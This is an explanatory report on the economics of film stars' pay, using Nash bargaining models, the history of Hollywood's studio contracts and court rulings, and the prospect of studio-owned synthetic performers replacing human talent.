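# Bargaining power when firms can own synthetic substitutes for human talent

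## What decides how much of a film's earnings its star gets?

A film actor, represented by an agent and often a lawyer, negotiates pay with the company that finances and owns the film, usually a studio or a streaming service. Small parts tend to pay at or near a union minimum, which leaves little to negotiate. Pay for a leading part varies enormously, and depends mostly on how much more the film will earn with this actor than with someone else, and on what each side can do if the talks fail.

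A star's pay can vary widely even for the same role. According to TheWrap's *‘Spider-Man’ Windfall* (2026), Tom Holland earned $250,000 for his first appearance as Spider-Man in 2016, $500,000 for his first lead in 2017, $4 million in 2019 and $10 million in 2021. His contract then ran out, and he negotiated a new one for *Spider-Man: Brand New Day* worth at least $20 million up front and more than $100 million in total, including bonuses that rise with ticket sales. The film has taken over $2 billion worldwide, so his pay is about a twentieth of ticket sales. It is a larger fraction of what the studio receives, because cinemas keep part of the price of each ticket. Audiences' attachment to him after seven appearances must have helped, and so must his freedom to refuse once he was out of contract. The economics of bargaining offers a way to separate these two effects.

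### Rent, fallback, bargaining power and residual claim

Economists use *rent* to mean pay or profit above the minimum needed to keep a worker or firm in its present activity. The *Glossary* of CORE Econ, a free economics textbook, defines it as the difference between what people get from the action they choose and what they would get from their next best alternative. If an actor gets $25 million for a film and would otherwise have earned $10 million from other work, $15 million of the pay is rent. The term doesn't imply that the money is undeserved.

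That next best alternative is the actor's *fallback*, or what he or she would get without a deal. The studio has one too, since it can cast somebody else. *Bargaining power* is the ability to get a larger share of the gain from a deal. It can come from a better fallback or from an advantage in the talks themselves, such as more patience or a better negotiator.

A *residual claim* is the right to whatever income is left after fixed payments. A studio that pays everyone a flat fee holds the whole residual claim on its film, so it keeps the profit from a hit and bears the loss on a flop. The biggest stars bargain for a share of the gains. According to the Forbes list in QOSHE's *The Highest-Paid Actors Of 2025* (2026), Tom Cruise took less money up front for the last *Mission: Impossible* film in exchange for "first-dollar gross", a percentage of revenue starting with the first ticket sold.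 This is better for the star than a residual claim because the studio's costs are not deducted first. Those deductions can be large. The Ankler, a newsletter on the film business, describes studio fees that wipe out a film's profits before anyone with a share of them is paid. Streaming services have mostly bought stars out instead, with a larger guaranteed fee in place of any share in later profits. Forbes estimates Denzel Washington's fee and buyout for *Highest 2 Lowest* at $35 million.

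### One star and one studio

In a hypothetical example, a film with a certain star in the lead would earn $100 million after every cost except her pay. With the best available replacement, it would earn $60 million after every cost, including the replacement's fee. If the star turns the film down, she can earn $10 million elsewhere, such as in television or on the stage. For now, we assume that only one studio could make the film.

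These figures (all in millions of dollars from here on) set the limits of the deal before anybody makes an offer. The star will not take less than 10. The studio will not pay more than 40, because at any higher price it would do better with the replacement. The distance between the two limits is the gain from the deal:

100 − 60 − 10 = 30

Hanssen and Raskovich (2015) study actors' contracts in old Hollywood in *The Property Rights Theory of Vertical Relations*. They similarly describe what the actor and studio have to divide as the extra box-office revenue the actor brings in.

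The standard way to predict where between 10 and 40 the pay will settle comes from Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash set out a few conditions that a reasonable settlement between two rational people would have to meet, without modelling their offers and counter-offers. They would not settle on one deal if another would leave both better off. If they would pick a certain deal from a long list, they would also pick it from a shorter version of the list that still included it. And if the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally, which is how Nash expressed the assumption that they have equal bargaining skill. He measured each side's gain relative to what it would get if they did not cooperate at all, and proved that the only deal that meets the conditions is the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.

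If the star's pay is *w*, her gain is *w* − 10 and the studio's is 40 − *w*. At a pay of 20 the product is 10 × 20 = 200. At 30 it is 20 × 10, again 200. It peaks in the middle, at 25, where each side gains 15 and the product is 225. So each side gets its fallback plus half of the gain:

- star: 10 + ½ × 30 = 25
- studio: 60 + ½ × 30 = 75

The equal split is an assumption. Later economists let the shares vary to allow for unequal bargaining power. A star who could get two thirds of the gain would earn 10 + 20 = 30. As Nash noted, an equal split of the money also requires that an extra dollar be worth about the same to each side across the range of possible deals. This is probably closer to true for a studio with twenty films a year than for an actor with one big offer, and an actor anxious not to lose that offer would settle for less than half.

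There is a simpler reason to expect a nearly even split. In a model by the economist Eric Rasmusen, whoever stands to get the bigger share also loses more if the talks collapse, so has less reason to be tough. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected Nash's rule to actual haggling. In their model, two sides take turns making offers, under pressure to settle from either impatience or the risk that the talks break down. They showed that as this pressure becomes very slight, the outcome approaches the one given by Nash's rule.

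The no-deal point depends on which kind of pressure the two sides face. If talks might break down, the fallbacks go into the formula as above. If the only pressure is impatience, and neither side earns anything while they talk, a fallback matters only if it is worth more than its owner would get anyway. An even split of the 100 would give the studio 50, but it can get 60 by walking away, so it gets 60 and the star gets 40. The breakdown version seems to fit film better, because a production has a start date and a studio can recast, and this report uses it from here on. But the 25 is less certain than the arithmetic suggests.

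A worker's fallback matters more when she has less bargaining power. If the star and the studio split the gains from a deal equally, an extra dollar on the star's fallback adds 50 cents to her pay. CORE Econ's *Changing the rules* works through a case in which the worker has no bargaining power and the employer makes an offer just good enough to keep the worker from leaving town. When the value of the worker's life elsewhere rises from 50 to 80, the offer rises by the same amount, from 51 to 81, and the employer's profit falls from 169 to 139.

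### How far to trust the rule

For ordinary wages, there is good evidence against a simple version of the idea that people are paid more when their alternatives improve. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, examines four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. More generous benefits make unemployment less painful, so wages ought to rise. The usual Nash model predicts 24 to 48 cents of extra pay for each extra dollar of benefit. The estimated increase was less than one cent, and the results rule out anything above three.

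This is a serious failure, but it concerns only one fallback, unemployment benefit. A film star who turns down a part takes another job instead, and both sides know roughly what that job pays. Her agent also negotiates every contract separately. Other workers sometimes bargain individually too. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) surveyed 772 German firms for *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market* and found most of them willing to do it. Still, the rule is a better guide to a star's contract than to pay in a shop or an office, so conclusions about stars need separate evidence before they are applied to shop or office workers.

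The other weak spot is the 40 that the star adds. Nobody can observe it directly, because a studio makes each film once, with one cast. Studios also tend to put stars in films they already expect to do well. *Empirical Generalizations on the Impact of Stars on the Economic Success*, which combines 172 earlier estimates with new data on 1,545 films, reports that studies that ignore this selection greatly overstate what stars are worth. After correcting for it, a star with a record of hits adds $12.46 million at the box office on average, while the effect of a star known mainly for artistic success is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Broadway offers a cleaner test, because the same show continues when its lead leaves. *Star Turnover and the Value of Human Capital* (Han and Ravid, 2017) uses these cast changes and finds that only the most talented stars affect a show's finances.

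A gap of 40 therefore applies to an exceptional performer in a big film, and most well-known actors are much easier to replace. If the gap were 12 and the fallback were still 10, only 2 would be left to divide.

### Two studios

Now suppose a second, identical studio also wants the star for its own film. She can make only one of the two films. Each studio would earn 100 with her and 60 without her.

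The old deal at 25 no longer holds. The studio that loses the star earns 60, so it would rather offer her 26 and keep 74. The first studio would then rather pay 27 than lose her, and the bidding continues until it reaches 40, where a studio is left with 60 whether it gets her or not. Nash's rule gives the same result. The rival's offer of 40 has replaced the 10 as the star's fallback, so the gain from the deal is 100 − 60 − 40 = 0, and she gets only her fallback of 40.

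A weaker rival also helps her, but less. If the second studio would earn 80 with her and 60 without her, it will bid up to 20. That bid becomes her fallback, and the first studio pays her 30.

| Who wants the star | Star's fallback | Gain to divide | Star's pay | Studio keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One studio | 10 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| One studio and a weaker rival | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Two identical studios | 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

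The star is equally good in all three rows. Her rent, the part of her pay above the 10 she could earn outside film, rises from 15 to 30 only because somebody else is bidding for her. To get the same raise from a single studio through talent alone, she would have to add 70 to the film's earnings instead of 40, lifting them from 100 to 130, since 10 + ½ × (130 − 60 − 10) = 40. Competition between employers therefore matters as much as talent, because it determines how close her pay gets to the most a studio would pay for her talent.

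Auctions of this kind do happen. After the success of the detective film *Knives Out*, studios and streaming services competed for the sequel. According to Forbes, Netflix won with a two-picture deal that included large guarantees for the director, Rian Johnson, and the star, Daniel Craig. They were bidding for a whole project, so the price does not show what Craig alone was worth. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School estimated that a star brings in about $3 million of extra revenue on average, and told The Harvard Crimson that higher salaries offset the increase, calling it "a zero-sum situation". This could be because studios bid against each other until the star receives all the extra revenue she brings in, or because they simply overpay.

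Holland's case falls somewhere between the rows. No rival could hire him to play Spider-Man, because the studios hold the rights to the character. But rivals could hire him for other films, and one hired him for *The Odyssey*, another of the year's hits.

When no rivals are bidding for a star, a studio can keep more of the film's earnings. Economists use the term *monopsony*, or *employer market power*, for an employer's ability to pay workers less than they add to revenue because few others would hire them. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, note that a lack of choice between employers is one proposed explanation for low and stagnant wages generally. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Hollywood studios got a similar effect with contracts that bound actors for years at fixed salaries so that no rival could bid for them.

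### A replacement that the studio can own

The replacement in the example is a person, so the studio has to hire her, and she has a fallback of her own and can leave. If the film makes her famous, she will cost more next time. Holland was once the $250,000 replacement himself. Human substitutes hold a star's pay down, but the good ones tend to become stars, and then the studio has to bargain with them too.

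Generative AI, software that produces new images, video and sound, may offer studios a different kind of replacement. A *digital replica* is a digital copy of a real, identifiable performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin from the American actors' union, gives the example of a copy made by scanning an actor during a production. A *synthetic performer* is an AI-made performer that is not recognisable as any real person. SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) defines this second term narrowly, excluding any digital character that a live actor voices or that its makers designed to resemble an actual performer. The union's 2026 agreement with the studios keeps to the same idea, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*.

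The best-known synthetic performer so far is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Her creator, Eline Van der Velden, said in 2025 that several talent agencies were considering signing Norwood. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was "not an actor" (*Dream machine*, 2026).

To use a replica of a living performer, a studio will normally need that person's agreement, and the person can ask for money in return. A synthetic performer has only an owner to bargain with, and that owner could be the studio itself. A column in TimesLIVE (2023), published during that year's Hollywood strikes, suggested that a studio that found stars' likenesses too expensive might build composite characters "not traceable to any single star" and promote those to stardom instead.

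Such a performer would be economically unusual because, as *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out, AI does work that used to belong to labour, but a firm can own and accumulate it like machinery and copy it almost at once. A human worker, as *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes, cannot be copied and does one job at a time. The star's rent comes from that kind of scarcity, and in the model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a supply of reproducible AI reduces such rents even where people keep their jobs. Ownership also affects bargaining, separately from copying. Hanssen and Raskovich start from the principle that whoever owns an asset, and can exclude others from it, bargains from a better position and gets more of the gain. Until now no studio could own the actor who might replace the star, so the question is how owning one would change the star's 25, or her 40.

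## How did Hollywood studios control their stars?

The first film companies kept actors' pay low by keeping them anonymous. Before 1910, most films ran for one or two reels of ten to fifteen minutes each, the camera stood so far back that faces were hard to see, and no actors' names appeared on the screen. Audiences picked out favourites anyway. They called one actress the "Biograph girl", after her company, and another the "Girl with Curls", and wrote in to ask who they were. According to Hanssen and Raskovich, the companies hid the letters from the actors because they feared demands for higher pay. The fear was reasonable, because an actress who knew that she added 40 to a film's earnings could ask for a share of it.

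Keeping actors' names secret worked only as long as every company did it, and Carl Laemmle, head of the production company IMP, broke the practice in 1910. He hired Florence Lawrence, known as the Biograph girl, by offering her a raise and promising her publicity. He then planted a story in a St. Louis newspaper that she had died in a streetcar accident, and ran an advertisement that blamed the "cowardly lie" on his rivals and listed her coming films. When she went to St. Louis to show that she was alive, fans tore the buttons from her coat.

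Other producers copied him. A famous name is worth as much to a rival as to the company that made it famous, so producers tried to hold their actors with exclusive contracts. Rivals hired them away anyway, and some of these disputes ended in court. *The law of motion pictures* (1918) records that the Triangle company sued to stop Artcraft from employing an actor named Hart, who had promised Triangle his exclusive services. By the 1920s the biggest stars were in the position of the star with two identical studios bidding for her, and were getting offers of a million dollars a year plus a percentage of net profits.

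### The truce of 1931

The studios then ran short of money. *Surviving the Great Depression*, a history of the studios in those years, reports that cinema attendance fell by more than 12 percent in 1931, while the average ticket price dropped from 30 cents to 20. Sound had more than doubled the cost of making a film. A hit brought in at most $500,000 and could cost $300,000 to $800,000 to make.

Two changes in 1931 helped the studios hold down their stars' pay. California raised the maximum length of a personal services contract from five years to seven, as Broderick (2021) recounts in *Warner Bros. v. Nelson*, a legal history based on the Warner archives. The trade paper Variety reported at the time that actors thought this helped only the producer. On December 21, the producing companies agreed not to "raid" one another for players, directors, writers or technicians for two years. No company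 would employ a star under contract to another without that company's permission.

It isn't certain how many companies signed. According to the text that Hanssen and Raskovich quote, "virtually all" of them did, but The Film Daily (1933) attributes an agreement on contract negotiations from the same month, possibly the same one, to a majority. The agreement needed only a few signatories to work, because eight studios took 95 percent of the industry's revenue. Five of them also owned cinemas, so a newcomer who outbid them for a star might have struggled to find good places to show the film. The agreement seems to have lasted well beyond its two years. The producers also jointly declared a 50 percent salary cut when the banks closed in March 1933, although Time's *Cinema* reported the next month that most major studios had already gone back to paying their contract employees in full.

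In the example, losing the second bidder cuts the star's pay from 40 to 25. But the truce covered only performers under contract, so a star whose contract had expired could still invite bids. This gave the studios good reason to want contracts that were slow to expire.

### Seven years, at the studio's option

Studios usually controlled their stars through the *exclusive term contract*, which binds a performer to one employer for several years. Humphrey Bogart signed one with Warner Brothers on December 10, 1935, when he was still playing supporting parts. It paid $550 a week for the first six months. Warner could then drop him or keep him for another six months at $600, then at $650, and so on for up to seven years in total. If each raise was $50, the last of the fourteen periods would have paid $1,200 a week.

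Only Warner had this choice. If audiences didn't take to Bogart, it could drop him within months. If they did, it paid him the salary already fixed and kept whatever else he earned for it, so it held the residual claim on his career. *High Sierra* and *The Maltese Falcon* made him a star in 1941, when his contract's schedule would have paid him about $1,100 a week. In January 1942 he signed a new contract that raised his pay by thousands of dollars a week and took away Warner's right to cancel. The raise suggests how far his fixed salary had fallen behind his value. Warner also gained from the new contract, which started another seven years when the old one had only about a year left.

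Most of the other terms limited what a star could do if she wanted to change the deal before it ended. She needed the studio's consent to appear in films, on stage or on radio for anyone else. The studio chose her roles and could lend her to another studio. Olivia de Havilland's 1936 contract with Warner made the producer the sole judge of whether a part suited her, according to the California Court of Appeal's *De Haviland v. Warner Bros. Pictures* (1944). If she refused a part, Warner could stop her pay until another actress had finished playing it, then add the lost time to the end of the contract.

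Illness could have the same result. De Havilland told the fan magazine Screenland that the studio guaranteed her only 40 paid weeks a year and scheduled the unpaid weeks when it suited the studio, so an actor who needed a rest at any other time went on suspension. The actor David Niven wrote that some of his colleagues took twelve or fourteen years to work off a seven-year contract.

### Which fallbacks the studios moved

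A star who wanted a raise mid-contract could threaten to work for a rival studio, leave films for the stage, or stay home until the contract expired. The no-raid agreement and the exclusivity clause kept her from working for a rival. The same clause barred her from stage and radio work, so she could earn money only outside entertainment. Studios also added the time she spent suspended to the contract's term, so staying home didn't bring its end any closer.

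The studio also became better able to do without any one star. Paramount at one point had 131 actors on its payroll. Balio notes in *The "Option Contract"* that even a star with the right to refuse an unflattering role gained little by it, since the studio gave the part to someone else. The replacement was often already under contract, and the studio knew what that actor could do.

Warner could replace de Havilland in films she refused without spending more on salaries. When the studio considered suing her for damages, it calculated what her refusals had cost. According to the figures Broderick found in the archive, she would have earned $60,165 for the four films she turned down, and her replacements cost $57,690. All four films made a profit. The figures don't show that she was worth no more than her replacements, because the films might have made more with her and Warner had fixed her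 salary years before.

In the example, suppose that a roster of contract players raises what the studio can earn without the star from 60 to 70, and that a ban on stage and radio work cuts her fallback from 10 to 4. Both changes are invented for illustration. With an equal split of the gain, her pay falls at every step, though she still brings the film's earnings up to 100:

| Situation | Star's fallback | Studio's fallback | Star's pay | Studio keeps |
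|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical studios bid | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The studios agree not to raid | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| The studio also has a roster | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| The star also cannot work on stage or radio | 4 | 70 | 17 | 83 |

These are the results of a new negotiation. A star in mid-contract was even worse off, because the studio could refuse to negotiate and hold her to the old schedule.

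The roster's weakness was that it consisted of people, so an actor who replaced a star could become an expensive star himself. Humphrey Bogart got the leads in *High Sierra* and *The Maltese Falcon* because George Raft, another Warner contract player, had turned them down. Within a year or so, Bogart was a star on a much more expensive contract.

### Bette Davis goes to England

Bette Davis tried to change most of these terms at once. She won her first Academy Award in 1936, under a contract signed in December 1934. That June, her lawyer demanded that Warner give her more money, a limit of four films a year, three months of vacation, a say over her cameramen and a five-year term. Jack Warner answered that he would agree to a raise if everything else stayed the same. A raise was probably the smaller concession, since a shorter term would have let her negotiate with other studios sooner, as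 an Oscar winner.

Bette Davis refused her next film, and Warner suspended her. She left for London to work for Toeplitz Productions, a British company that was not part of the Hollywood studios' truce on bidding for stars. Ludovico Toeplitz swore in an affidavit that he could not replace her in time and stood to lose more than £38,000 if he had to cancel. Warner asked an English court for an injunction.

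English judges would not order anyone to perform, but since an 1852 case about an opera singer they had been willing to enforce a performer's promise not to appear for anyone else. The judge in Davis's case barred her from working for other producers for three years or until her contract ended, whichever came first. He reasoned that she could still earn a living in other work, though a poorer one, and so would "not be driven, although she may be tempted", to go back to Warner. In economic terms, he was willing to lower her fallback but not to remove it. (The quotation is from a law textbook extract on vLex's *Warner Brothers Pictures, Incorporated v Nelson* (1936) page; Nelson was Davis's married name.)

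Warner's case relied on Davis's contract, which described her services as "special, unique, extraordinary". Studios used this wording because it helped them get injunctions, since money can't make up for the loss of someone irreplaceable. Yet Warner's own witness, the producer Alexander Korda, said under cross-examination that nobody in the film industry was indispensable, as reported in The Hongkong Telegraph's *Film Contract 'Life Sentence,' Says K.C* (1936). Korda was probably right about a studio with plenty of actors to choose from. But he also said that well-known stars without long-term contracts were very few and expensive to hire, which was Toeplitz's difficulty.

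Davis's barrister, Sir William Jowitt, did better against the suspension clause. He argued that if she worked for no one until 1942, when the contract was due to end, she still would not be free, because none of that time would count. He called it "a life sentence". The next day Warner gave up its right to extend the contract, for the purposes of the injunction. Its English lawyers privately called the clause the most troublesome in the contract and suggested limiting any extension to a definite period, such as six weeks. Warner considered this but kept the clause, and continued to use it until de Havilland defeated it in court in 1944.

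Some stars did successfully resist studio control. James Cagney got out of his Warner contract in 1936 by proving that the studio had broken it. *Independent Stardom* (2008), an essay on 1930s actresses, describes how Barbara Stanwyck won higher pay in a dispute with Warner and Columbia, and how some women avoided long-term contracts altogether. These stars had unusual drawing power or a good legal argument, and most contract players had neither.

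### What the actors got out of it

Many actors were delighted to sign. The producer Samuel Goldwyn hired Niven from among the extras at $100 a week. Niven signed in such a hurry that he missed both the clause that let Goldwyn drop him every three months and the twelve weeks a year without pay. He bought a car to celebrate, drove it to the studio to show it off, and learned that he had been laid off for six weeks.

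Even so, a contract gave actors regular work, which was rare in their trade. *Selling Stars*, a history of the star system, counts film stars among the best-paid people in the country at the time. At the London trial, Warner's barrister said he would consider perpetual servitude himself on Davis's terms. Loans to other studios were not always a punishment either. Korda said actresses often asked for them when they heard of a good part.

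Studios also trained their players in acting, singing, riding, fencing and table manners, and paid them to attend, whereas actors today pay for such lessons themselves. One actor spent six weeks on salary learning the sabre from an Olympic champion before filming began. Hanssen and Raskovich suspect that studios had to pay because performers on fixed salaries have less reason to invest in their skills when the studio will collect most of the return.

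The studios argued in their defence that finding stars was expensive and most newcomers failed, so they had to keep successful players' pay low to cover the cost of trying out the others. There is some evidence for this. Roughly 2,000 actors were under contract at some point between 1932 and 1942, and on average they were listed for only two and a half of those eleven years. The true average is longer, because some had signed before the period or stayed on after it, but many careers must have ended at an early option date.

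Most of the valuable actors also signed again when the studio offered a new contract, and agents of the time reported that clients often preferred security to the bigger but riskier rewards of freelancing. Bogart, who quarrelled constantly with Warner over his parts, re-signed too. These choices were voluntary, but they are limited evidence of what actors wanted, because the main studios had helped to make freelancing unattractive by agreeing not to compete for one another's players.

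### Owning a career without owning a person

"The studios owned you, and they wanted their property in great shape," said Jean Porter, a contract player at MGM, quoted by Hanssen and Raskovich (2020) in *Does Vertical Integration Spur Investment?* A studio could not legally own an actor, but it could decide which films she made, stop anyone else from using her, and keep what was left after paying her salary. Economists who define ownership as the power to exercise control would call this close to ownership. Hanssen and Raskovich compare the studios to American power companies that signed very long contracts with coal mines because regulation made it difficult to buy them.

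The substitute was imperfect because, as they put it, an actor could refuse to perform, "unlike an owned machine". When an actor left, the studio also lost the actor's *persona*, meaning the name, look, voice and character that the public recognises. Studios did a great deal to make these personas. They paid for new teeth, coached accents, and told couples when to be seen together. Hanssen and Raskovich argue that even if an actor's only value lay in playing one fictional character that the studio owned, the studio would still have to share the gains from every sequel with the actor. Tom Holland's pay for Spider-Man fits this argument well.

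A synthetic performer is a persona with no person behind it, so it cannot turn down a part, hold out for more money or leave for a rival. A seven-year limit on personal service contracts would not apply to it, because it is not an employee. The studio would still need software vendors and skilled workers to make it perform, and they might bargain hard too. But the studio could own the face that audiences came to see, which Warner never did with Davis or Bogart.

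## What changed after the court rulings of 1944 and 1948?

Olivia de Havilland's seven-year term at Warner Brothers ended on May 5, 1943. Her pay had risen from $250 a week to $2,500, and she was willing to stay on looser terms. According to *Doing the Deal* (Carman and Drake, 2015), she asked for $75,000 a film for three films, plus the right to make at least one film a year elsewhere. Her best parts, including Melanie in *Gone with the Wind*, had come on loan to other producers. Warner claimed that she still owed it 25 weeks to make up for the time she had been suspended, mostly for refusing parts.

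She sued that August. Both sides accepted the facts and Warner's right to suspend her without pay. They disagreed only over whether Warner could add the suspensions to a contract that had already run for seven years. California would not enforce a contract for personal services for longer than that, but Warner read the limit as seven years of actual work. Stahl (2014) reports in *Employee in a Cage?* that, by Warner's count, she had served only six years and about 26 weeks.

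Judge Charles Burnell of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled for Olivia de Havilland on March 14, 1944. He wrote that a producer who bore an actress ill will could assign her parts that would destroy her popularity, suspend her when she refused them, and keep extending the contract until it amounted to "life bondage". The California Court of Appeal upheld his decision on December 8. It held that the law's seven-year limit meant calendar years, because the legislature could easily have written "years of service" and had not. It also held that an actor could not waive the limit. Only people who had agreed to work for more than seven years needed the law, so if such an agreement counted as a waiver, the law would protect nobody. The judges added that workers who become more skilled should have a chance to seek "the highest obtainable compensation". The California Supreme Court refused to hear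 Warner's appeal, though Hanssen and Raskovich wrongly credit it with the ruling.

The decision left studios with much of their power. They could still sign a newcomer for seven years, choose her parts and stop her pay if she refused one. But she now lost less by refusing. Before the ruling, a star with six months left on her contract could stay at home for six months and still owe Warner six months. Afterwards, she would lose half a year's pay and then be free to offer her next film to every studio. In the running example, that film is worth 40 to her if two studios bid for it, and 25 if only one does.

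Rival studios did not rush to bid for de Havilland. Broderick notes that Jack Warner tried to stop them from hiring her, though she later went to Paramount and won an Academy Award there. In 1945 a federal appeals court also freed the actor Robert Cummings from Universal, but for a different reason. Universal had broken his contract by refusing to pay him when he returned from a suspension, and the court rejected its claim that it could keep him suspended indefinitely.

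The seven-year limit is now section 2855 of California's Labor Code. Recording artists also used it. Stahl recounts that the singer Olivia Newton-John relied on it in a 1979 dispute with MCA Records, and that in 1987 the record companies' trade association obtained an amendment that excluded recording artists from the limit's protection.

### What the Paramount case decided

Histories of Hollywood often pair de Havilland's victory with a second case, which the US government brought in 1938 against eight film companies. It concerned how they distributed films and five of the companies' ownership of cinemas. By 1945 the studios owned all or part of 17 percent of the country's cinemas, and those cinemas produced 45 percent of film rental income.

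On May 3, 1948, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld findings in *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc.* that film companies had conspired to fix minimum ticket prices. It also upheld a ban on block booking, in which a distributor refuses to rent a cinema one film unless it takes others. The government had also accused the studios of monopolising film production, the side of the business that hires actors. The trial court rejected that charge and the government did not challenge the finding, so actors' contracts were not at issue.

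The Supreme Court held that owning both studios and cinemas is not illegal in itself. It set aside the trial court's findings on whether the five companies should have to sell their cinemas and told that court to consider the question afresh, rather than ordering a sale itself. Later decrees, including the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Judgment as to the Paramount Defendants*, separated the studios from their cinemas. Paramount split into a film company and a cinema chain, and the other four companies also parted with their cinemas.

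### Did the breakup free the stars?

Exclusive contracts were already in the minority three years before the Supreme Court's 1948 ruling, which suggests that the ruling did not cause their decline, or at least came late in it. By 1945, only 261 of the 1,054 Screen Actors Guild members with featured billing were under exclusive contract to a major studio, according to the film historian Douglas Gomery, whom Hanssen and Raskovich quote. The closest earlier figure comes from Hanssen and Raskovich's own data, which imply that about 400 actors were under contract in an average year between 1932 and 1942. The two counts cover different groups of actors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

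De Havilland's case can't explain much of that either. The appeal court ruled only weeks before 1945 began, and it directly released only actors whose seven years were already up. The ruling may have persuaded studios to sign fewer newcomers, but that would have taken time to show in the totals.

The Paramount case may have had effects before it ended. Hanssen and Raskovich point out that by the mid-1940s the courts had already stopped the studios from buying more cinemas and had restricted block booking. The studios' loss of their cinemas could also have helped stars indirectly. Independent producers found it easier to get their films shown, which gave stars more companies to work for, and by 1958 independents were making 65 percent of Hollywood's films. Cinema owners who could pick films one at a time would also want each film to have its own attraction, such as a famous lead.

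But some stars had left the system, or got much better terms within it, without a court's help. Carole Lombard went freelance in 1937, when her seven-year contract with Paramount ended. That year she became Hollywood's highest-paid star, with a say over her directors, co-stars and scripts. Carman and Drake give much of the credit for such deals to a few good agents, including Myron Selznick and Charles Feldman. They also cite the view that Bette Davis and James Cagney ended up in court partly because their agents had negotiated badly.

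Taxes gave stars another reason to leave studio payrolls. Since the 1930s, many freelance stars have reduced their tax bills by working through their own companies, which hire them out to studios. High wartime tax rates on large salaries must have made this arrangement more attractive, regardless of what the courts did.

For less famous actors, falling demand was probably more important than the court rulings. Cinema attendance dropped after the war, and television took more of the audience in the 1950s. A studio that makes fewer films has less use for a roster of a hundred actors. In one account that Hanssen and Raskovich quote, it seemed overnight that "everyone was expendable except the big names", and well-paid supporting players were among the first the studios dismissed.

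These causes overlapped, and most of them weakened the old contracts, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The 1944 ruling has the clearest link to stars' bargaining power because it dealt directly with their contracts. The 1948 ruling probably sped up a change that had already begun.

### From salaries to shares

Humphrey Bogart's contracts show how much terms had changed for a major star. His first two with Warner had been exclusive. The one he signed in December 1946 ran for 15 years but required only one film a year for Warner, and it left him six months of each year to work for other companies. He could therefore use outside offers in negotiations at any time, instead of once every seven years.

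Stars also began to ask for a share of their films' earnings. Greenberg Glusker (2019), a Los Angeles law firm, says a golden age for talent began in 1950, when the agent Lew Wasserman negotiated James Stewart's deal to star in Universal's *Winchester '73*. Stewart took a share of the profits instead of his usual salary, which gave him part of the residual claim that studios had normally kept.

Such deals existed before Stewart's. Weinstein (1998), in *Profit-Sharing Contracts in Hollywood*, traced them to the start of the studio era, though the early ones differed from today's. The table below lists some that Carman and Drake describe, and John Barrymore's, which the accounting firm GHJ reports in a summary of Weinstein's paper.

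| Performer | Date of deal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| John Barrymore | 1930 | 10 percent of gross revenue from the first dollar |
| Katharine Hepburn | 1933–34 | 5 to 12.5 percent of gross receipts, plus salary |
| Irene Dunne | 1933 | 15 percent of gross receipts, once a film had earned back twice its budget |
| Marx Brothers | 1934 | 15 percent of gross receipts |
| Claudette Colbert | 1934 | 2 percent of gross receipts, plus $65,000 |

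These contracts were not the norm, and shares became much more common after 1948. Economists disagree about why. Weinstein thinks explanations based on incentives, such as giving stars a reason to work harder, are unlikely. Hanssen and Raskovich read him as favouring two others, that the studio and the star wanted to split the risk of a flop and that one side often knew more than the other about a film's prospects. In an earlier solo paper, Raskovich attributed the change to the separation of studios from cinemas. If he is right, the Paramount ruling changed stars' pay indirectly, by altering how studios and cinemas bargained with each other.

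Being paid a share of a film doesn't show that a star keeps more of the value she adds, because a share can be small and a salary can be large. Measuring that would require comparing stars' total pay with their effect on revenue. Hanssen and Raskovich write that stars' earnings "skyrocketed" after the studio era, but give no figures. They also cite the economist Abraham Ravid, who concluded that modern stars capture the full value they add to a film. In the running example, that value is the 40 a star gets when two identical studios compete for her.

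Carman and Drake report that studios responded in part with inventive accounting, used since the 1970s to reduce the "net profits" due to stars. This led the biggest stars to insist on a share of gross revenue instead. Streaming also made profits harder to share, because a subscription service does not earn a separate sum from each film. Greenberg Glusker notes that Netflix was unwilling, and arguably unable, to offer talent a share of a title's hypothetical profits.

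### Who pays to find the next star?

If stars now keep most of the value they add, a studio has less reason to look for new ones. This is the best economic argument for the old contracts. It comes from *property rights theory*, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed to explain why firms own some assets and hire others. In the theory, two parties each put effort or money into a project in ways that no contract can specify, then bargain over the proceeds. Whoever owns the key asset does better in that bargaining, so the owner invests more beforehand and the other party invests less. Ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more.

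A film studio invests in an unknown actor by casting her. Nobody knows whether audiences will like her until they see her in a film, and no contract can specify which part will bring out her appeal. The studio also gives up the chance to cast someone it knows to be good.

Suppose that trying an unknown in a lead costs the studio 5 in expected earnings, and that she has a one in twenty chance of turning out to be a star who would add 40 to each of ten later films. These numbers are again invented, and they ignore interest. The studio's expected gain depends on what it would have to pay her once she was famous:

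| After she becomes a star | Her pay per film | Studio's gain per film | Expected gain from trying her, before the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical studios bid for each film | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one studio can hire her, and they negotiate | 25 | 15 | 7.5 |
| An old contract fixes her pay at 12 | 12 | 28 | 14 |

With open bidding, the studio would lose 5 by trying her, so it casts a familiar actor instead. She could earn 10 outside film, so stardom would bring her an extra 30 on each of ten films, and a one in twenty chance of that is worth 15 to her. She would therefore be willing to pay the studio 5 for the part, but few unknown actors have $5 million.

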